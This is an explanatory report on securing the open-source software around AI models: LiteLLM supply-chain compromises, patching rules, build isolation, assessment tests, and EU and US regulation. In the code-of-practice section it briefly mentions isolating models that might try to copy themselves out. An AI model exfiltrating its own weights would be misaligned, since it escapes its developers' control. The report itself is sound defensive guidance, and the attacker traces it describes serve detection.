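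These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they don't give a typical time to exploitation. Attackers may also start before anyone publishes the flaw, as they did with Ray's open job interface in 2023. But the table shows that no single waiting period works for every release. A three-day wait, PyPI's example, would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and the one on Telnyx. It would not have protected someone who installed torchtriton on 29 December, when the package was four days old, though a week would have. For LMDeploy, even a one-day wait would have been too long.

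If everyone waited to install new releases, malware might take longer to find. FutureSearch found the March malware only because the company had installed it. However, researchers also scan new uploads without using them in real systems, and those scans continue while others wait.

Ordinary bugs are another reason to wait before installing an update. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes how a routine update in June stopped the company from billing its customers for six and a half days. In July, two other LiteLLM versions broke prompt caching for some customers of Amazon's AI service. Every request still succeeded, but LiteLLM reports that the affected teams spent two to three times as much per day.

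Never updating a package is no safer. According to pepy.tech's *litellm*, version 1.83.10 accounted for 8.9 million downloads in the quarter to early December 2026, or 2.9% of the total. Earlier in the year, LiteLLM had recommended a release from that line to fix a flaw in how its gateway checked keys. But 1.83.10 predates the fix for a later flaw that let strangers in with a made-up key. Some users may have pinned their version after the first warning and missed the second.

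A provider can separate the two kinds of update with this rule:

| Situation | What to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw, or a stranger could reach it | Block the affected function at once, then install the fix | Hours to block it, one day to patch |
| Only people with an account, or other machines on the internal network, can reach it | Install the fix without a waiting period | One week |
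| The flaw is in a function the provider has switched off | Record the reason and include the fix in the next routine update | One month |
| The release contains no security fix | Wait seven days, then test it | One month |

A provider whose customers have accounts should treat most flaws in the second row as if they were in the first. Blocking comes before patching because it leaves time to check the new release. If a proxy already refuses requests to the vulnerable path, spending a few hours on those checks does little harm.

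That check is necessary because an attacker could disguise malware as an urgent fix. The operator should install exactly the version the advisory names, and confirm the version number in a second source, such as the OSV database. If the developers offer a small fix for the version already in use, that is better than jumping to the newest release. The operator then installs the package in a container without keys and looks for new `.pth` files, a new `sitecustomize.py`, and unexpected connections.

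Comparing a package with its public source code can also reveal tampering. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malicious files in the October release did not appear in any public version of the code. Four other files also differed, but those differences were harmless and appeared in legitimate releases too, so someone has to read the differences before judging them.

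Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, and AI agents have made it easier to turn a fix into an attack. LiteLLM therefore now sends fixes for the most serious flaws to users of a private registry before publishing them. Those users have time to update, but everyone else stays vulnerable for longer and doesn't know it. If a private fix leaks, attackers will also have it before the public does.

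### Setting up the process

Most of these protections need to be in place before an advisory arrives. The company with the leave-policy chatbot, which uses LiteLLM as its gateway, could set them up in this order:

1. **Choose fewer packages.** Before adding one, a developer checks what else it installs, and whether its maintainers answer security reports and repair older versions. Sometimes a few lines of code are enough. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was not affected, because it sends web requests directly and doesn't use that package.
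2. **Fix the versions and their checksums.** A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, including dependencies. `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` create one, while `pip freeze` records only versions. If somebody replaces a file after the company has locked it, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. A lock file doesn't help if the first copy was already malicious, so the waiting period has to apply whenever a developer creates a new one.
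3. **Do the same for build tools.** The company identifies each GitHub add-on by its commit, as it does for downloaded models. A label isn't enough, because its owner, or an attacker, can move it to different code, as happened with Trivy.
4. **Run an internal mirror.** This is a server that holds approved packages. Developers and build systems install only from there, and the firewall blocks PyPI. The mirror holds back releases less than seven days old, with an exception that two people have to approve. It also reserves the names of the company's own packages, so that a stranger's package with the same name can't replace them.
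5. **Isolate the builds.** Tests, scans and publishing run in separate environments, and only the publishing step can request a key. The first two can connect only to the mirror. A malicious scanner would then find no publishing key and have nowhere to send other data.
6. **Use short-lived publishing keys.** PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature gives a project's build system a key that expires soon after each release. The October attack shows that the company must also protect the build system itself. Approval should need a physical device, and the company should not relax that rule in a busy week.
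7. **Save a component list for every build.** The list should include hashes and the machines on which the company installed the result.
8. **Subscribe to advisories.** The company follows the security page of each important project, as well as an independent database. LMDeploy's own notice appeared three days before GitHub's main listing. Email alone is too slow for malicious packages. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, alerted a large security mailing list the day after PyPI had removed the malware. The mirror should therefore check a database automatically and block any version that appears there.

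The company can test the arrangement with harmless packages. If it changes one byte of a package on a copy of the mirror, installing that package should fail. Requesting a release published the day before should also fail. During a test build, a programmer can print the names of all environment variables in the scanning step to check that none of them holds a key.

The company can also practise an urgent fix. One employee writes a fake security advisory about the gateway, and the others have to find every copy, block the affected path and install a specified version. If finding the copies takes two days, the company can't meet the one-day limit in its rule.

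### When no patch exists

Some flaws stay open for months, as Chroma's did after its developers left reports unanswered. The company should decide in advance who may switch off a service, because that may be the only safe response. Usually there are milder options:

- switch off the vulnerable function, if the program allows it;
- put a proxy with a login in front of the program, or block the affected port;
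- move the program to a machine without valuable keys or internet access;
- apply a patch from a trustworthy third party, and test that it actually closes the flaw;
- replace the program.

Each temporary measure needs an owner and an expiry date, when the company either renews the measure or replaces the component. Otherwise, people forget why a port is closed, and a later change may open it again.

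### After installing a malicious package

Removing the package is not enough, because the malware may already have copied keys and installed other programs. Datadog advises treating every machine that installed one of the March versions as compromised unless the operator can prove that the malware never ran. The operator can disconnect the machines, replace their keys and rebuild them in the same way as an exposed Ollama server. A malicious package also calls for some extra work:

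- Use the component lists and build logs to find every affected machine.
- Look for what the malware left behind. In March, this included `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py` and Kubernetes containers with names beginning `node-setup-`.
- Begin with the keys that can publish software when replacing keys.
- Delete the stored copies that pip and uv keep of downloaded packages, or the next installation may bring the malware back.
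- Check any software that the provider itself released in the meantime, since the attackers may have used its keys to reach its customers.

Failing to revoke a single key can allow another attack. In May, LiteLLM's staff identified the master key as one to revoke, but attackers used it in October.

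## Judging whether a provider has done enough

An assessor, such as a customer's security team or an outside auditor, rarely has time to read all of a provider's code and settings. A few practical tests can still reveal the most serious weaknesses. Laws and official guidance also set expectations, but they seldom specify how secure a particular server must be.

### Tests to ask for

The assessor should run each test or watch someone run it, because software and settings change too often for last year's report to be reliable. The assessor and the provider need to agree on the tests in writing first, since several of them look like attacks.

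| Test | Evidence to ask for | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scan | A scan of all ports from another network, next to the provider's inventory | A port answers that the inventory omits or marks as internal |
| Inside scan | A scan of the inference cluster from an ordinary employee's laptop | Any of the cluster's internal ports answers |
| Request without a key | Replies from every path and management port, with no key and with an invented one | A server returns data or starts any work |
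| Harmless test model | A model whose pickle, Python file and chat template would each create an empty file if their code ran | An empty file appears, or a production server loads the unsigned model |
| Outgoing connection | Attempts by the inference server, a training job and a software build to reach the assessor's website | The website records a visit |
| Repeated prompt | Cached-token counts and response times after two customers send the same long random text | The second customer gets the benefit of the first one's cache |
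| Unauthorised job | The scheduler's reply to a job without a token, and the result when a valid job tries to overwrite an old checkpoint | The first job starts, or the checkpoint changes |
| Search without permission | The answer and the retrieved chunks when an ordinary employee asks about an invented phrase in a restricted file | The phrase appears in either |
| Planted vector | The database's reply when the chatbot's account tries to add a ready-made vector | The database accepts it |
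| Timed emergency patch | A timed record of a drill, from the fake advisory to a version check on every copy | The team misses a copy or takes more than a day |
| Revoked key | Logs from after the provider cancels and replaces one gateway key | The old key still works, or the service stops |

The assessor should repeat each refused request with a valid key or as a permitted user and confirm that it succeeds, because requests also fail when the server is switched off.

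A provider that fails the outside scan, the request without a key or the test model should close off the affected service until it has fixed the problem, because a stranger may be able to get in the same way. The repeated-prompt test matters only if customers share a server. A company that rents its model from someone else can't test the cluster, but it can ask the supplier for its test results and test its own gateway and database.

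Some suppliers will offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Both cover only the systems that the company included, so the assessor should check whether those systems include the GPU machines, the vector database and the build system.

These tests check for known kinds of failure, so a provider can pass them all and still run software with an unpublished flaw.

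### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest security duties apply to high-risk systems and to the most capable general-purpose models. The leave-policy chatbot probably isn't high-risk, but a system that used the same software to rank job applicants would be.

The Act's main security rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change its use, output or performance. The rule lists poisoned training data, poisoned models, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The general duty would also cover open ports and malicious pickle files, which the rule doesn't list.

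In July 2026, the EU postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives late technical standards as one reason. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. A provider therefore has no finished EU standard that explains what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity means for an inference server.

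*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. One gap is that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but this requirement doesn't name cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider will get. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let the provider meet its own obligations. But the rule exempts anyone who publishes tools or components under an open-source licence, so a provider can demand such an agreement from the seller of a closed database but not from the maintainers of vLLM, Ray or Chroma. The European Commission's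 *Recital 89* only encourages open-source developers to document their work.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act sets a separate cybersecurity duty for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* quotes the requirement as "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July amendments did not delay it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, developers can meet the duty by securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. A company that only runs someone else's model doesn't normally have this duty.

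Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The security part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks each company to name the attackers it intends to stop, then take suitable measures. Several of these apply directly to third-party software:

- The company updates its software regularly. The code sets no deadline for a patch.
- Only software and people that need the weights may have access to them, and the company checks this list at least every six months.
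- A security team reviews every interface that can reach the weights, or an automated tool does. A company could meet this point with the tool alone.
- The company encrypts stored weights, decrypts them only in temporary memory, and keeps a register of every device that holds a copy.
- It checks training data for tampering and isolates models that might try to copy themselves out.
- It arranges outside reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report flaws, as far as the risk justifies them.

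A company may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose, if it explains why in a report to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent the theft of dangerous weights, but a weaker model may handle the same medical notes and personnel files as a stronger one. An assessor who cares about customers' data has to rely on data-protection law and the contract instead.

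### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that companies sell in the EU. The Commission published guidance on it on 27 July 2026, which is not legally binding. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act applies when users receive software to run themselves, and usually not when they only reach it over the internet. For AI software, the guidance suggests these results:

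| Activity | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Running vLLM and selling access to the model's answers | Usually outside the Act |
| Selling an AI server that customers install, with vLLM inside | Manufacturer |
| Selling an app that needs the seller's own remote inference server for one of its functions | Manufacturer, with the remote server counted as part of the product |
| A company publishing a free and a paid version of a gateway | Manufacturer of the paid version, "steward" of the free one |
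| An individual publishing a free package without making money from it | Outside the Act |
| Contributing code without controlling releases | Not responsible for the project |

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are using. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that sells an installable gateway, for example, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in it. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe incidents, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. Products already on sale when these duties began are also covered.

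Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that manufacturers must also check the open-source components they include and tell the maintainers about any flaws they find. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

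Lawmakers added the steward category after talks with open-source developers, according to GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024). A steward is an organisation that supports open-source software intended for commercial use but doesn't sell it. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* lists a steward's duties, which include having a documented security policy that covers how to handle vulnerabilities. Stewards don't have to report attacks until December 2027, and the European Commission says they can't be fined under the Act.

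Companies that give software away but earn money from a related service are harder to classify. Under the guidance, free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, but not merely because the publisher also sells support. Several companies that publish vector databases and schedulers sell hosted versions of their free software, so their classification may depend on how closely the free and hosted versions are linked.

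### US guidance

US guidance on this software is mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2024. It extends NIST's general advice on writing software to models and training data. It recommends that developers check the origin and integrity of any model they acquire and test it for malicious content before using it.

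*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is more useful to an operator. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries. It advises operators to inspect downloaded models in a separate environment, require logins on interfaces, and keep weights in a restricted part of the network. An assessor could base much of the test table on this advice, but it does not define a passing result.

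CISA and the FBI publish *Product Security Bad Practices*, which calls default passwords dangerous and says software companies should take responsibility for the open-source components they use. CISA's list of exploited flaws sets mandatory deadlines, but only for federal agencies. A customer can make such guidance binding on its supplier by writing it into the contract.

### RAND's security levels

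RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker a company could probably stop from stealing its weights. The budgets below are RAND's estimates of what such an attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
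| 2 | A professional hacker making a limited effort | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

An inference server has to read the weights to use them, so encrypting the stored file doesn't protect them from the server or any package running inside it. Third-party software with access to the weights therefore affects which security level a company can reach.

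A training cluster with an open job port doesn't even reach level 1, because anyone who finds the port can copy the weights. Requiring logins, isolating networks and installing updates promptly will stop most attackers at the first two levels. An attacker at level 3 can afford to look for a new flaw or compromise a supplier, so the provider also needs to review its packages and isolate its builds. The LiteLLM attackers compromised a supplier, but nobody has published what their campaign cost.

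At levels 4 and 5, a company should assume that attackers know of flaws in its inference server that the developers don't. RAND recommends reducing the number of programs that can reach the weights and limiting how much data can leave. Limiting outgoing data works because weights are much larger than answers. If a cluster could send out only one megabit a second in total, copying Llama-3-70B's 140 GB would take about 13 days, which gives a security team time to notice. A busy service needs a higher limit, which gives the team less time.

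RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not reach level 5 without years of work and government help. Its estimates of what attacks cost may now be too high, because AI agents have made it cheaper to find flaws and build attacks. No official body certifies a company's level, so a company that claims level 3 has usually assessed itself.

### What laboratories publish

The leading laboratories describe their security mainly in terms of goals and types of control. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND security levels for models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says more about methods, describing limits on data leaving the systems that hold model weights, two-person approval for access to the weights, and controls on which programs staff may run. Anthropic said these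 protections were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, including some state-backed groups.

OpenAI gave the most detail about the software itself in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Its research clusters used Kubernetes on Microsoft's cloud, blocked outgoing connections by default, and ran some riskier jobs in gVisor, which adds a layer between a container and the operating system. None of these documents lists the packages that can access the model weights or reports how quickly its publisher patches them.

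*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' commitments with the third draft of the code. Such a comparison shows what a company has publicly promised, but not whether it keeps those promises.

Outsiders can scan a laboratory's public addresses, test its interfaces within the rules of its bug bounty programme, and check whether customers share a cache. They can't see its internal ports, the age of its software or the permissions of a training job. Publishing a full component list would help outsiders judge the software's age, but would also show attackers which flaws to try. A laboratory could instead publish how long it takes to install urgent patches, or let an independent assessor inspect the list and report the result.

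Apple has shown that more openness is possible. For Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs some of its AI features, Apple publishes the software of each production release. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they run a published release. Researchers can therefore look for flaws and check that Apple hasn't secretly changed the software. This design depends on Apple's control of both the devices and the servers, so a laboratory whose customers use ordinary browsers would find it hard to copy.

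### Who should carry the duty

Volunteer maintainers have a good case that the duty belongs to others. They give their code away, usually under a licence that excludes any warranty, and don't know who runs it or with what data. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, puts the responsibility on manufacturers, who need to understand the risks and known flaws of the open-source software they use. If maintainers were liable for every installation, many would probably stop publishing. Users can still reasonably expect maintainers to read security reports, or to say publicly that nobody is reading them.

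Companies behind open-source projects have a weaker case because they control their software's defaults. They can fairly argue, as Ray's developers did about the trusted network, that they don't control where people install the software. Their case is weakest when they sell a hosted version that has the protection missing from the free one.

A cloud host can scan its own addresses without looking inside any machine, and warn customers whose Ray or Ollama ports are open. It also provides many of the system images that customers start from, and can make those safe by default. Hosts reply that they rent out machines and that their customers choose what to run. They also have good reasons not to look at customers' data, but neither of these measures requires that.

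A deploying provider has no excuse for an open port or an example password, even if it is a small company that can't audit PyTorch. It chose the software, loaded the documents and took on the customers, and only it knows which employees may read which file.

It is most sensible to give each task to whoever can do it most easily. The companies behind the projects would set safe defaults, hosts would warn about exposed machines, and the provider would handle permissions, patching and testing. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, EU law will go partway towards this division for products that companies sell. A provider that builds a hosted service from free components still has most of the duty, because the service is usually outside that Act and the AI Act exempts open-source suppliers.

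Such a provider can still buy a support contract that commits a project's developers to answer reports and repair older versions within a set time. Orrick explains that, under the Commission's guidance, selling support separately doesn't by itself turn a free project into a commercial product, so maintainers can accept the work without taking on a manufacturer's duties.
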